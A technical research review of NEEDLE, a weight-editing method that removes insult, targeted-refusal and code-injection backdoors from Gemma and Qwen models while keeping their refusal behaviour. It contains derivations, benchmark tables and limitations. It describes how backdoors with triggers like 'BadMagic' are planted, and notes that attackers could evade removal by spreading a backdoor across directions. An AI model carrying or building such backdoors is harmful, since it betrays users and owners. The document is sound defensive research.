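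Random directions are a fairly lenient comparison, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction overlaps little with the ones a model uses heavily, so changes along it may affect later layers less. A stricter control would use directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot. The classifier's refusal label also doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from broken text. The test covered only one layer per model, whereas NEEDLE estimates and protects a separate subspace at each of 23 layers.

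### Estimating the backdoor direction

NEEDLE starts with the difference in means described in the background section, δ = μᵗ − μᵒ, where μᵗ is the mean for triggered responses at a given layer and μᵒ the mean for ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues then subtract the part that lies along the ordinary mean:

b̃ = δ − μᵒ(μᵒᵀδ) / ‖μᵒ‖²

Dividing b̃ by its length gives the backdoor direction b. Since b is perpendicular to μᵒ, the average component of ordinary responses along b is zero. Setting the component to zero therefore gives it its typical value without the trigger. This avoids the problem Marshall and colleagues identified in plain projection, where zero may be typical of neither group.

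For example, let μᵒ = (10, 0) and μᵗ = (13, 4), so δ = (3, 4). Without the subtraction, the estimated direction would be (0.6, 0.8), and removing it would change the ordinary mean to (6.4, −4.8). With the subtraction, the direction is (0, 1). Removing it leaves the ordinary mean at (10, 0) and changes the triggered mean to (13, 0), so the trigger's 3-unit effect along the ordinary mean remains.

The correspondence is less exact for a weight edit, because each edit removes only what its own layer writes along b, while the average of zero is a total over all the layers so far. Suppose that on ordinary prompts the earlier layers write an average of 2 units along b and the current layer writes −2. Editing the current layer removes the −2 and leaves an average of 2.

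Kim and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find out what b encodes. The lens estimates which words a vector in the residual stream makes more likely in the output. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the top words included "stupid", "idiots" and "incompetent". For code injection, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", from the inserted line of code, and "Bad" and "MAGIC", from the trigger. Random directions gave unrelated words.

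The researchers conclude that the direction is specific to the attack. But the insults could also mean that it is the general hostility signal mentioned in the background section. Removing that signal could affect how the model writes an angry character's dialogue, which the researchers did not test.

### Estimating the refusal subspace

For the refusal subspace, Kim and colleagues collected the model's responses to harmful prompts and used WildGuard to label each one as a refusal or as compliant. They formed 100 pairs, matching each refusal with a compliant response to a different prompt in the same harm category.

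Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, which mixes recognising harm with refusing. In NEEDLE both groups of prompts are harmful, so the average difference should mainly concern the response. But the subspace may leave out much of the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found. The procedure also needs a model that answers some harmful requests. If a model complied with only 2% of them, an editor would need about 5,000 responses to find 100 compliant ones.

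Let μʳ and μᶜ be the mean activations for refused and compliant responses, and let m be the midpoint between them. The first basis vector comes from their difference, minus the part along the midpoint:

r̃ = (μʳ − μᶜ) − m(mᵀ(μʳ − μᶜ)) / ‖m‖²

Dividing r̃ by its length s = ‖r̃‖ gives the unit vector r. Because r is perpendicular to the midpoint, the average component along r is s/2 for refused responses and −s/2 for compliant ones.

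This helps explain why removing r had only a moderate effect in the causal tests, where the models still refused 48.4% and 69.5% of the requests. The researchers added r using the full distance s, which moves the average compliant response to the refused average. Removing r sets the component along r to zero, which moves the average refused response only to the midpoint between the two averages.

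The other three basis vectors describe how the contrast between refusing and complying varies across pairs. For each pair, Kim and colleagues subtract the compliant activation from the refused one, then subtract the mean difference and remove any components along m and r. Singular value decomposition of the 100 resulting vectors gives the directions along which they vary most, and the first three of these, together with r, form the columns of R.

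Refused and compliant responses both have an average component of exactly zero along each of the three directions, because the directions are constructed to be perpendicular to both the midpoint and the mean difference. A difference in means would therefore never find them. They may reflect different styles of refusal, but they may also reflect subject matter and writing style, because each pair combines responses to two different prompts. Some of the backdoor's overlap with them could come from such general variation. They are protected because, in the causal test, removing these three stopped more refusals than removing r did.

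Wollschläger and colleagues, by contrast, found their concept cones with a search that directly rewarded control over refusal. NEEDLE's basis takes much less compute to find, but its construction doesn't guarantee that every direction in it affects refusal.

### The protected edit

The edited matrix W′ has to meet the two conditions from the background section, one for removing the backdoor direction and one for protecting refusal:

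bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

Ordinary weight orthogonalisation meets only the first, because b lies partly inside the refusal subspace. NEEDLE therefore takes only the part of b outside that subspace,

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

and makes the edit along u:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The proof needs two facts about u. First, u is perpendicular to every refusal direction, because RᵀR = I:

Rᵀu = Rᵀb − RᵀRRᵀb = Rᵀb − Rᵀb = 0

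Second, bᵀu equals ‖u‖². To see this, write b as u + RRᵀb. Then

bᵀu = uᵀu + bᵀR(Rᵀu) = ‖u‖² + 0

Multiplying the edited matrix by Rᵀ and by bᵀ now gives the two required results:

RᵀW′ = RᵀW − (Rᵀu)(bᵀW) / ‖u‖² = RᵀW

bᵀW′ = bᵀW − (bᵀu)(bᵀW) / ‖u‖² = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0

Both hold for every input, as long as u is not zero.

Kim and colleagues describe this as the smallest change that meets both conditions. To check, let ΔW be any permitted change, so that RᵀΔW = 0 and bᵀΔW = −bᵀW. Since b = u + RRᵀb, these conditions imply uᵀΔW = −bᵀW. Any part of ΔW perpendicular to u would make the change larger without helping to meet this requirement. The smallest change therefore lies entirely along u, which gives NEEDLE's formula.

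### A worked example

Suppose the model has one refusal direction, r = (1, 0, 0), and the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their overlap is 0.6. Removing the part of b along r gives u = (0, 0.8, 0), with ‖u‖² = 0.64.

Let the layer write (4, 2, 7) for some input. Its component along b is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The two methods give

ordinary removal: (4, 2, 7) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, −1.2, 7)

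protected removal: (4, 2, 7) − (4 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8, 0) = (4, −3, 7)

Both results are perpendicular to b, so neither has a backdoor component. Ordinary removal reduces the refusal component from 4 to 1.6, while protected removal leaves it at 4. However, protected removal moves the output 5 units, 1.25 times as far as the 4 units for ordinary removal.

After the protected edit, a layer that originally wrote (x₁, x₂, x₃) writes (x₁, −0.75x₁, x₃), so the second coordinate no longer depends on x₂. A harmful request with no trigger may produce a large refusal component x₁, in which case the layer also writes a large negative amount along u. The refusal component is intact, but later layers receive a signal that the original model might not have produced.

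One version of *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image-generating models, also moves vectors along u, but by an amount that depends on their component along u instead of b. An output of (4, 0, 0), which lies entirely along r, then stays the same and keeps its component of 2.4 along b. NEEDLE changes that output to (4, −3, 0), which has no component along b. If an output inside the refusal subspace has a component along b, an edit must either change the output or leave part of the backdoor direction in it.

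The main version of the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* also gives each direction a weight based on how much the concepts to be kept vary along it, so there is no sharp boundary between protected and unprotected directions. NEEDLE, by contrast, protects four directions completely and does not protect a fifth, even if it is nearly as important.

### How overlap increases the size of the edit

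The factor of 1.25 depends only on the overlap c. Since b has length 1 and the part inside the refusal subspace has length c, the part outside has length

‖u‖ = √(1 − c²)

For an output x, ordinary removal makes a change of size |bᵀx|. Protected removal makes a change of size

|bᵀx| · ‖u‖ / ‖u‖² = |bᵀx| / √(1 − c²)

In the example, c = 0.6 gives 1/√0.64 = 1.25. The factor grows with c because only movement outside the refusal subspace is allowed, and each unit of movement along u reduces the component along b by only √(1 − c²). As c approaches 1, this reduction approaches zero and the movement needed grows without limit. If c = 1, b lies entirely within the refusal subspace, so u is zero and the formula fails (see the background section).

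The edited layer's output along u also grows. For each unit the layer writes along the part of the refusal subspace that overlaps with b, it writes −c/√(1 − c²) units along u. The table gives the size of both effects for some of the average overlaps reported above and for a hypothetical overlap of 0.99.

| Overlap c | Example | Size relative to ordinary removal | Amount written along u per unit of refusal |
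|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Code injection, Qwen | 1.01 | −0.17 |
| 0.40 | Insult, Gemma | 1.09 | −0.44 |
| 0.59 | Insult, Qwen | 1.24 | −0.73 |
| 0.86 | Targeted refusal, Qwen | 1.96 | −1.69 |
| 0.99 | Hypothetical | 7.09 | −7.02 |

For the insult and code injection backdoors, protecting refusal makes the edit only slightly larger. The actual factor by which the edit grows differs between layers and is disproportionately large in layers with above-average overlap.

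A high overlap also makes the edit more sensitive to errors in b. When b lies almost entirely inside the refusal subspace, u is the small remainder, so even a small error in b can change u's direction. With an overlap of 0.40, an error of 0.05 in b can turn u by about 3 degrees. With an overlap of 0.99, the same error can turn u by nearly 20 degrees, and the edit then moves activations along a largely accidental direction.

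### Relation to other ways of erasing a concept

The edit multiplies the original matrix by I − ubᵀ/‖u‖². Multiplying by this factor twice has the same effect as multiplying once, so it is a projection. The projection is oblique because it moves vectors to the plane perpendicular to b at a slant rather than straight towards it.

Oblique projections can also make a change smaller. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a concept from activations with as little disturbance as possible, gives a simple example. A coordinate x₁ and a label z are each −1 or +1 at random, and a second coordinate x₂ is their sum. Setting x₂ to zero erases all information about the label, with an average squared change of 2. Replacing x₂ with x₁ also erases it, but reduces the average squared change to 1 because x₁ predicts part of x₂.

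*LEACE* uses correlations in the data to reduce the total disturbance. NEEDLE does not use them, and its edit is larger but keeps the chosen directions fixed. In that respect, NEEDLE is closer to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which describes an oblique projection that removes the linear relationship between activations and one concept while preserving their relationship with another.

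### Correcting the drift between layers

The refusal components of the residual stream can change even when every edited matrix meets the refusal condition (see the background section). This can happen in two ways.

The simpler one arises because each layer has its own refusal subspace. In the worked example, the difference between the protected output and the original is (0, −5, 0), which is perpendicular to r. But if the next layer's refusal direction is (0.96, 0.28, 0), the same difference lowers the refusal component there by 1.4. The residual stream carries the difference forward, so this loss occurs even if the next layer's blocks write the same output as before.

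Those blocks also read the altered stream, so they write different amounts along the refusal directions. Peng and colleagues had described this effect for fine-tuning.

NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift at each one. It first applies the protected edit to the layer's attention and MLP output matrices. Then it runs the partly edited model on stored text and calculates

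d = Rᵀ(h − h̄)

where h is the layer's output in the original backdoored model and h̄ is its output in the edited model. The four numbers in d are the amounts by which the refusal components have fallen short. To restore them, NEEDLE makes a second change to the MLP output matrix, the last matrix in the layer that writes to the stream.

This second change must not bring the backdoor direction back. Writing along the columns of R could do so, because they overlap with b. Kim and colleagues therefore use adjusted directions:

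V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖²

The same two facts about u imply that bᵀV = 0 and RᵀV = I. Each column of V therefore adds one unit along its own refusal direction and nothing along b or the other refusal directions. In the worked example, V is (1, −0.75, 0). If the refusal component has fallen by 2, adding 2V = (2, −1.5, 0) restores it and leaves the component along b unchanged, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.

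A weight change can't simply add the right d to each token, since the layer has to compute the correction from its own intermediate vector z. NEEDLE therefore looks for a matrix C such that Cz approximates d, and adds VC to the output matrix. It finds C by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖Cz_i − d_i‖² + λ‖C‖²

The sum runs over token positions in the stored text. For the insult backdoor, this text consists of 200 responses to harmful prompts and 100 to ordinary ones. Each response supplies four positions: the last token of the prompt and the tokens a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the response. This gives 1,200 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in z, so without the penalty many matrices could fit the examples equally well. The penalty makes the solution unique and keeps its coefficients small.

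If the rows of Z are the vectors z_i and the rows of D are the corresponding d_i, the solution is

Cᵀ = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹D

The matrix to invert has only one row and column per example, and the calculation needs no gradient-based training. Kim and colleagues use a light penalty, setting λ to a thousandth of the average squared length of z. With a single example of average length, the regression would correct 99.9% of the drift. It corrects less along patterns in z that are weak in the examples, where an exact fit would require large coefficients.

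The correction has a cost that follows directly from the algebra. If W″ is the MLP matrix after both changes,

bᵀW″ = 0 but RᵀW″ = RᵀW + C

The matrix still writes nothing along b. It no longer meets the exact condition for refusal, but the refusal components of the stream approximately match the original ones on the stored text. On other prompts, the match depends on how well the regression generalises. For example, a request in another language might produce intermediate vectors for which C predicts the drift poorly. Including ordinary prompts in the stored text should help stop the correction from adding refusal where none is needed.

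Gemma normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, so the regression needs a further approximation. Kim and colleagues multiply Rᵀ by the derivative of the normalisation at each observed output. This works well for small corrections but is less accurate for large ones, because large corrections change the derivative.

### When the backdoor is itself a refusal

A targeted refusal backdoor makes it hard to estimate the backdoor direction b. The model refuses when the trigger is present and answers otherwise, so the usual difference in means largely measures refusal. Removing that direction would weaken the refusal behaviour the method is meant to protect.

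Kim and colleagues therefore compare activations on the same response. For each prompt, they generate the model's ordinary answer without the trigger. They run the model on this answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after the triggered prompt, and average each run's activations over the answer's tokens. Using the same answer in both runs removes differences caused by the wording of refusals and answers. The remaining difference comes from the trigger in the prompt and whatever the model still computes because of it, which could include a tendency to refuse.

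Across Gemma's edited layers, the trigger's measured effect along the backdoor direction was two to four orders of magnitude smaller for targeted refusal than for the insult backdoor. A signal this weak makes errors in b more likely, and the high overlap makes those errors more serious.

The protected edit preserves the refusal components for every input, including harmless prompts with the trigger, where the refusal is the backdoor's effect. Kim and colleagues deal with this by adding the 100 triggered prompts, with their ordinary answers, to the regression and using the refusal components recorded without the trigger as targets. The correction is therefore trained to lower the refusal components on triggered harmless prompts while maintaining them on harmful ones, which makes it part of the removal for this attack. It can succeed only if the two kinds of prompt produce sufficiently different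 intermediate vectors, because C gives similar corrections for similar inputs.

If a backdoor unlocks harmful answers by suppressing refusal, the protected edit would also preserve the suppressed refusal components. An editor might then need to add harmful prompts containing the trigger to the regression, using the components from refusals without the trigger as targets.

Targeted refusal was also unusually difficult in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which reports that refusal backdoors resist steering more than others do. The paper suggests that they may reuse the mechanisms behind legitimate refusals. If so, a better estimate of the backdoor direction could reduce its overlap with refusal but not eliminate it.

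It is unclear how far the same-response estimate reduces the overlap between the backdoor direction and the four-dimensional refusal subspace, because Kim and colleagues report two different figures for Qwen. They give 0.73 when explaining why the usual contrast is unsuitable. In their layer-by-layer analysis, they give 0.86 for the same model, attack and number of dimensions, averaged over the edited layers, but do not specify which estimate of b they used.

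If both figures describe the usual contrast, at least one must be wrong or cover a different set of layers. If 0.86 belongs to the same-response estimate, the new estimate overlaps with refusal even more than the old one. An overlap of 0.73 would make the edit about 1.5 times as large as ordinary removal, while 0.86 would make it almost twice as large.

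## What the tests of protected backdoor removal found

NEEDLE's equations determine only what each edited matrix outputs, so the edited model's answers have to be tested. Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on 12 backdoored models, which covered every combination of two original models (Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507), three backdoors (insult, targeted refusal and code injection) and two types of trigger. One trigger was "BadMagic", and the other was a year at the start of the prompt ("Current year: 2024", or "Current year: 2027." for code injection).

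The tests compared NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwriting, CROW and BD-VAX, which all involve further training. Of these, only overwriting uses the trigger, as NEEDLE does.

Attack success is the share of 200 triggered prompts whose answers contain a keyword from the attacker's response or, for code injection, the exact secret key. Capability loss is the percentage by which the average score on five benchmarks falls below the backdoored model's score. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the other two, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following instructions), require written answers. The WildGuard classifier measured safety from answers to 749 harmful prompts.

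The last measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, shows how far a defence shifts the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The backdoored model first writes an answer to each of 200 prompts without the trigger. At every token of the answer, the researchers compare its probabilities p with the defended model's probabilities p′:

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two models agree. Suppose the backdoored model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. A defended model that gives them 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.51.

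### Average results

The table gives averages over the attacks on each model. A negative capability loss is a gain.

| Defence | Attack success: Gemma | Qwen | Capability loss: Gemma | Qwen | KL: Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
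| Overwriting | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% | 0.73 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success and the smallest average shift in predictions (measured by KL divergence) on both models. The KL averages exclude code injection, where the gap was much smaller (0.02–0.03 for NEEDLE and 0.05–0.07 for overwriting). The harmful-response rate rose by an average of 3.95 percentage points in Gemma and fell by an average of 3.74 in Qwen, but the change in Qwen varied widely between attacks, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

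Three of the competitors did better on capability, scoring higher than the backdoored model itself. Planting the backdoor had probably lowered some of the backdoored models' scores. The two Qwen models with the insult backdoor averaged 64% on the five benchmarks, while those with other backdoors averaged 69–71%. BD-VAX brought the two insult models up to 69%, but NEEDLE left them at 63% and 65%. KL divergence is measured against the backdoored model, so such a recovery counts as a shift. That fits the aim of leaving ordinary answers unchanged, but a model's owner might welcome the recovery.

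CROW reduced attack success on Gemma nearly as much as NEEDLE did, but it badly damaged the model. In one code injection model, it lowered the IFEval score from 74% to 32%. Its learning rate was five times that of the other fine-tuning methods, which may explain much of the damage. Li and Kim had already criticised earlier defences for relying on aggressive fine-tuning settings.

NEEDLE's average capability loss was small, but some individual scores changed more. IFEval scores fell by as much as 4.4 points and rose by as much as 3.1, while no multiple-choice score changed by more than about 2 points. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations, and reported in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. Three of the five scores in NEEDLE's average could miss such damage.

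### Results by type of backdoor

The average attack success rates combine three very different results. This table gives the range over both models and both triggers.

| Backdoor | NEEDLE | Overwriting | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.5–3% | 0–1% | 0–22.5% | 0–10.5% | 0–15% |
| Targeted refusal | 0–15.5% | 0.5% | 92–100% | 1.5–93.5% | 3–96.5% |
| Code injection | 0% | 84–91.5% | 95–99% | 0–95.5% | 12.5–74% |

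For the insult backdoor, the few keyword matches that remained after NEEDLE may be false positives. The list includes "Negative", which an ordinary answer to a question about sentiment might contain. In all four edited models, answers to triggered prompts matched the list no more often than answers to ordinary prompts.

Overwriting, which uses the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE, removed the backdoor more completely in seven of the eight insult and targeted refusal models, though sometimes by only one or two prompts. Its poor average comes entirely from code injection, and the choice of training prompts probably explains much of that failure. The code injection backdoor acts only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The attacker's training data also included triggered prompts on other subjects, with normal answers. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's backdoor direction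 from coding prompts but trained the overwriting defence on everyday Alpaca prompts with the trigger added, so most of its examples taught the model to give normal answers it already gave. Overwriting with coding prompts would have been a fairer comparison and might also have removed the backdoor.

The comparison also leaves out two relevant methods that did well in their developers' own tests: BEEAR and the method of Lin and colleagues.

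*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently found that clean fine-tuning and CROW did little to reduce attack success. The researchers planted five backdoors that unlock harmful answers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average attack success was 74–78% without a defence, 73–79% after clean fine-tuning and 72–79% after CROW. Their own method lowered it to 39–50% by steering activations towards the refusal direction of a trusted base model, but an owner in the setting NEEDLE assumes has no such model.

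### How much protecting refusal helps

Kim and colleagues tested what each part of NEEDLE contributes by removing the "BadMagic" insult backdoor from Gemma with several versions of the edit. The table shows how much each version raised the harmful-response rate and how many of the 749 prompts that increase represents.

| Version | Increase in harmful-response rate | Extra harmful answers | Attack success |
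|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.01 points | 105 | 5.5% |
| One refusal direction protected | 11.62 points | 87 | 2.0% |
| Four protected, edit in a single step | 7.10 points | 53 | 3.0% |
| Four protected, no drift correction | 6.70 points | 50 | 2.0% |
| Full NEEDLE | 5.83 points | 44 | 3.0% |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. All versions answered the same prompts, so the gap that chance could produce between two versions depends on how many prompts received different verdicts. If n verdicts differed, and each was equally likely to differ in either direction, the gap would rarely exceed 2√n prompts.

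The full method produced 61 fewer harmful answers than the unprotected edit. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large even if all 749 verdicts had changed, since 2√749 is about 55. Protecting four directions in a single step led to 34 fewer harmful answers than protecting one. Chance would rarely produce that gap either unless more than about 290 verdicts changed, which seems unlikely because the two edits are so similar.

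The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Protecting one direction instead of none prevented 18 harmful answers, which could be chance if more than about 80 verdicts changed. The full method's advantage over the single-step edit is 9 or 10 answers, which would be convincing only if fewer than about 25 verdicts changed. Its advantage over the edit without drift correction is 6 or 7 answers, which would be convincing only if fewer than about 11 changed. The paper does not report how many verdicts changed.

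Small design choices also change the harmful-response rate by about as much as the drift correction does. When the researchers fitted the correction with LASSO instead of ridge regression, the rate fell by 0.67 points in Gemma and rose by 1.33 points in Qwen. They conclude that both the protection and the sequential correction reduce the damage to safety. Their figures support this well for the protection, but hardly at all for the correction on this attack.

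In Qwen, the second model tested, removing the same insult backdoor without protection raised the harmful-response rate by 12.77 points (96 prompts), while full NEEDLE raised it by 3.96 points (30 prompts). Protection clearly helped in both models. But each result comes from a single backdoored model, so it is unclear how much the benefit would vary if someone planted the same backdoor again.

Protection was also incomplete. With it, Gemma still gave 44 extra harmful answers, 42% of the number without protection. These could be due to refusal directions missing from the subspace or to changes elsewhere in the residual stream.

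The choice of tokens for estimating the backdoor direction also mattered. In a test with the unprotected edit, averaging over all the answer tokens left attack success at 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen, while using only the last prompt token left it at 100% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen. In Gemma, then, the direction has to be estimated from the answer. In Qwen, the last-token version lowered the harmful-response rate by 5 points even without protection. An editor who can accept somewhat less complete removal might therefore use this version instead of protection to avoid the loss of safety, although this result covers only one backdoor in one model.

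### Which layers to edit

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE's usual range of layers with two others on the same Gemma backdoor.

| Layers edited | Attack success | Increase in harmful-response rate | Capability loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3.0% | 5.83 points | 0.21% | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0% | 2.48 points | 3.45% | 0.21 |
| 1–34 (all) | 0% | 2.08 points | 4.05% | 0.22 |

Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely and led to 16 extra harmful answers instead of 44. However, the capability loss rose to 4.05%, or about 2.5 points on the average benchmark score, and the shift in predictions more than quadrupled. The early layers seem to be responsible, since editing layers 1 to 22 did almost as much damage as editing all of them.

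The researchers chose the later range partly because the trigger's effect along the estimated direction gets stronger from the middle layers onwards. Where the effect is weak, errors make up more of the estimate, so the edit may remove something the model needs for ordinary text. It is less clear why editing the early layers reduced the number of harmful answers. A less capable model may give fewer answers that are useful enough to count as harmful, but the capability loss here is modest.

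Choosing which layers to edit involves a trade-off between ability and safety. An owner who cares more about refusing harmful requests than about benchmark scores could reasonably edit all the layers. The evidence for either choice is limited because it comes from one backdoor and three ranges of layers.

### Why targeted refusal is harder than code injection

With targeted refusal, NEEDLE has to remove one kind of refusal while protecting another. After the edit, no attacks succeeded in Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, but 6.5% did with the year trigger. In Qwen, 11.5% (23 of 200 prompts) succeeded with "BadMagic" and 15.5% (31 of 200) with the year trigger. Without the trigger, refusal phrases appeared in at most 1.5% of the edited models' answers, so false matches alone don't explain the successful attacks in the three models that had them.

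Of the six models with the "BadMagic" trigger, only Qwen with targeted refusal had an attack success rate above 3% after the edit. Overlap with the refusal subspace is a plausible reason, since this model also had the highest overlap (0.86). In Gemma, where the overlap was 0.62, triggered prompts produced refusal components as large as those of harmful prompts before the edit. Afterward, activations on triggered prompts grouped with those on ordinary prompts, while harmful prompts kept their refusal components. The correction evidently separated refusals caused by the trigger from refusals of harmful prompts in Gemma, which is necessary to remove this attack while preserving refusal behaviour.

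Overwriting removed the targeted refusal backdoor more reliably than NEEDLE, leaving 0.5% attack success in all four models. But it raised the harmful-response rate by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the overwriting data might reduce the increase from overwriting, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

Code injection involves no such conflict, because the backdoor inserts a line of code and its direction overlaps little with the refusal subspace. None of the 200 triggered coding prompts produced the secret key in any of the four edited models. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the test would miss a model that inserted a slightly different key.

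The edit also left coding ability largely intact. Scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which test whether generated programs work, changed by −2.4 to +6.7 points. The largest gain corresponds to 11 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. CROW was the only competitor to bring code injection below 10% in any model. It did so only in Gemma, where it lowered HumanEval scores by 8 to 11 points.

### A larger model and full fine-tuning

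The 12 main models were small, and Kim and colleagues had planted their backdoors with LoRA. An attacker who updates all the weights might create a backdoor spread over more directions. The researchers therefore also planted the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, with LoRA, and in both 4-billion-parameter models with full fine-tuning.

| Model | Attack success before | After NEEDLE | Change in harmful-response rate | Capability loss |
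|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, LoRA | 100% | 0.5% | 0.00 points | −0.14% |
| Gemma 4B, full fine-tuning | 100% | 5.0% | +1.34 points | −0.01% |
| Qwen 4B, full fine-tuning | 100% | 2.0% | +2.54 points | −1.31% |

Removing one direction per layer was enough to remove the backdoor in all three models, which is good evidence that this backdoor stays concentrated even when training can change every weight. KL divergence was only 0.01 in each model.

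The safety results look better than those for the main insult models, where the harmful-response rate rose by 5.83 points in Gemma and 3.96 in Qwen with the same trigger. But for these three models, the researchers added 1,500 training examples, including 500 safe refusals of harmful requests, to the 1,000 they had used before. This extra training may have made refusal more robust or easier to separate from the backdoor, so the improvement can't be credited to model size or full fine-tuning. The researchers also did not report results for an unprotected edit or any competing method on these models, so it is unknown whether protecting refusal made a difference there.

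### What the tests leave open

Attack success measures only whether the attacker's response has disappeared, not whether the model gives its normal answer instead. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* shows the difference using a backdoor that makes a model apologise and refuse. Subtracting a vector from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect. But the share of good answers recovered to only 46% of its normal level, even at the best layer. At the layer where attack success was lowest, 69.5% of the answers were a slightly reworded apology.

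The keyword list in the NEEDLE tests is broader, since any answer containing "sorry" counts as a targeted refusal. But an edited model that answered "I can't help with that" would still pass. The tests don't rate the quality of the edited model's answers to triggered prompts.

NEEDLE also requires the trigger and the rule for inserting it, so an owner has to find them first, for example with the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output. It is therefore better suited to the "You are stupid!" backdoor than to one that subtly changes a model's advice. According to the same article, partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. The NEEDLE tests used only the exact triggers, so they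 don't show whether such variants still work after the edit.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the backdoor's known effect. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Finding the trigger might be unnecessary if removing a known backdoor also weakened unknown ones, which Bouger and colleagues hope to achieve by further training. But nobody has shown that a narrow edit such as NEEDLE's would do this, and its narrowness might well prevent it.

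All the attacks in the NEEDLE tests are synthetic and link an explicit trigger to a fixed response. The attacker can add training data but can't control the training process. Someone who did control it could try to give activations with and without the trigger similar averages, or spread the backdoor over many directions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to evade this kind of removal. They also did not test any backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

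The tests also did not cover whether the backdoor returns when someone fine-tunes the edited model or poisons it again. Much of the mechanism that recognises the trigger may survive, because NEEDLE changes only output matrices and leaves layers 1 to 11 untouched. Research on removing dangerous knowledge gives a reason for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study of 23 models whose developers had tried to make them forget how to carry out cyberattacks. The models appeared to have forgotten on a standard test, but 14 of them still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers.

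## How to measure the safety a defence costs

The measured loss of safety depends on which model the defended model is compared with. Kim and colleagues compare each edited model with the backdoored model it came from, the only version an owner has in their setting. But the training that planted the backdoors had already changed how the models responded to harmful requests. The table gives the harmful-response rates on the 749 test prompts before and after NEEDLE, with the change in percentage points.

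| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "BadMagic" | 47.5% to 53.4% (+5.8) | 37.4% to 41.4% (+4.0) |
| Insult | Year | 64.3% to 67.3% (+3.0) | 57.0% to 28.5% (−28.5) |
| Targeted refusal | "BadMagic" | 6.8% to 15.9% (+9.1) | 4.4% to 6.9% (+2.5) |
| Targeted refusal | Year | 4.4% to 8.7% (+4.3) | 1.2% to 2.9% (+1.7) |
| Code injection | "BadMagic" | 23.1% to 24.0% (+0.9) | 24.8% to 24.7% (−0.1) |
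| Code injection | Year | 23.4% to 23.9% (+0.5) | 24.8% to 22.8% (−2.0) |

Before any defence, the rates ranged from 1.2% to 64.3%. All six Gemma models came from the same original. Kim and colleagues do not report the original's rate, but the highest and lowest rates among the six are 60 points apart, so at least one must differ from the original's by 30 points or more. By the same reasoning, at least one Qwen model's rate must differ from the original Qwen's by about 28 points or more.

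If a model already gave many harmful answers before the edit, a small change in that rate doesn't mean that the edited model is safe. In the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the year trigger, NEEDLE raised the harmful-response rate by only 3 points, but that brought it to 67%. Clean fine-tuning, overwriting and BD-VAX each cut this model's attack success to 0.5% or less and lowered its harmful-response rate to 42–44%. NEEDLE preserved the refusal behaviour that the model had left, but any of these three would have been better for an owner who cared about safety.

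### How planting a backdoor weakens refusal

Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor using Alpaca prompts. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusal even without a backdoor, so the high rates in the insult models could come from ordinary fine-tuning, from learning to be hostile, or from both. The code injection models were trained on coding requests and general conversations, and their rates started at only 23–25%.

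Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. For each configuration, they also trained a control on the same data without the poisoned examples. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the training data also included the same harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

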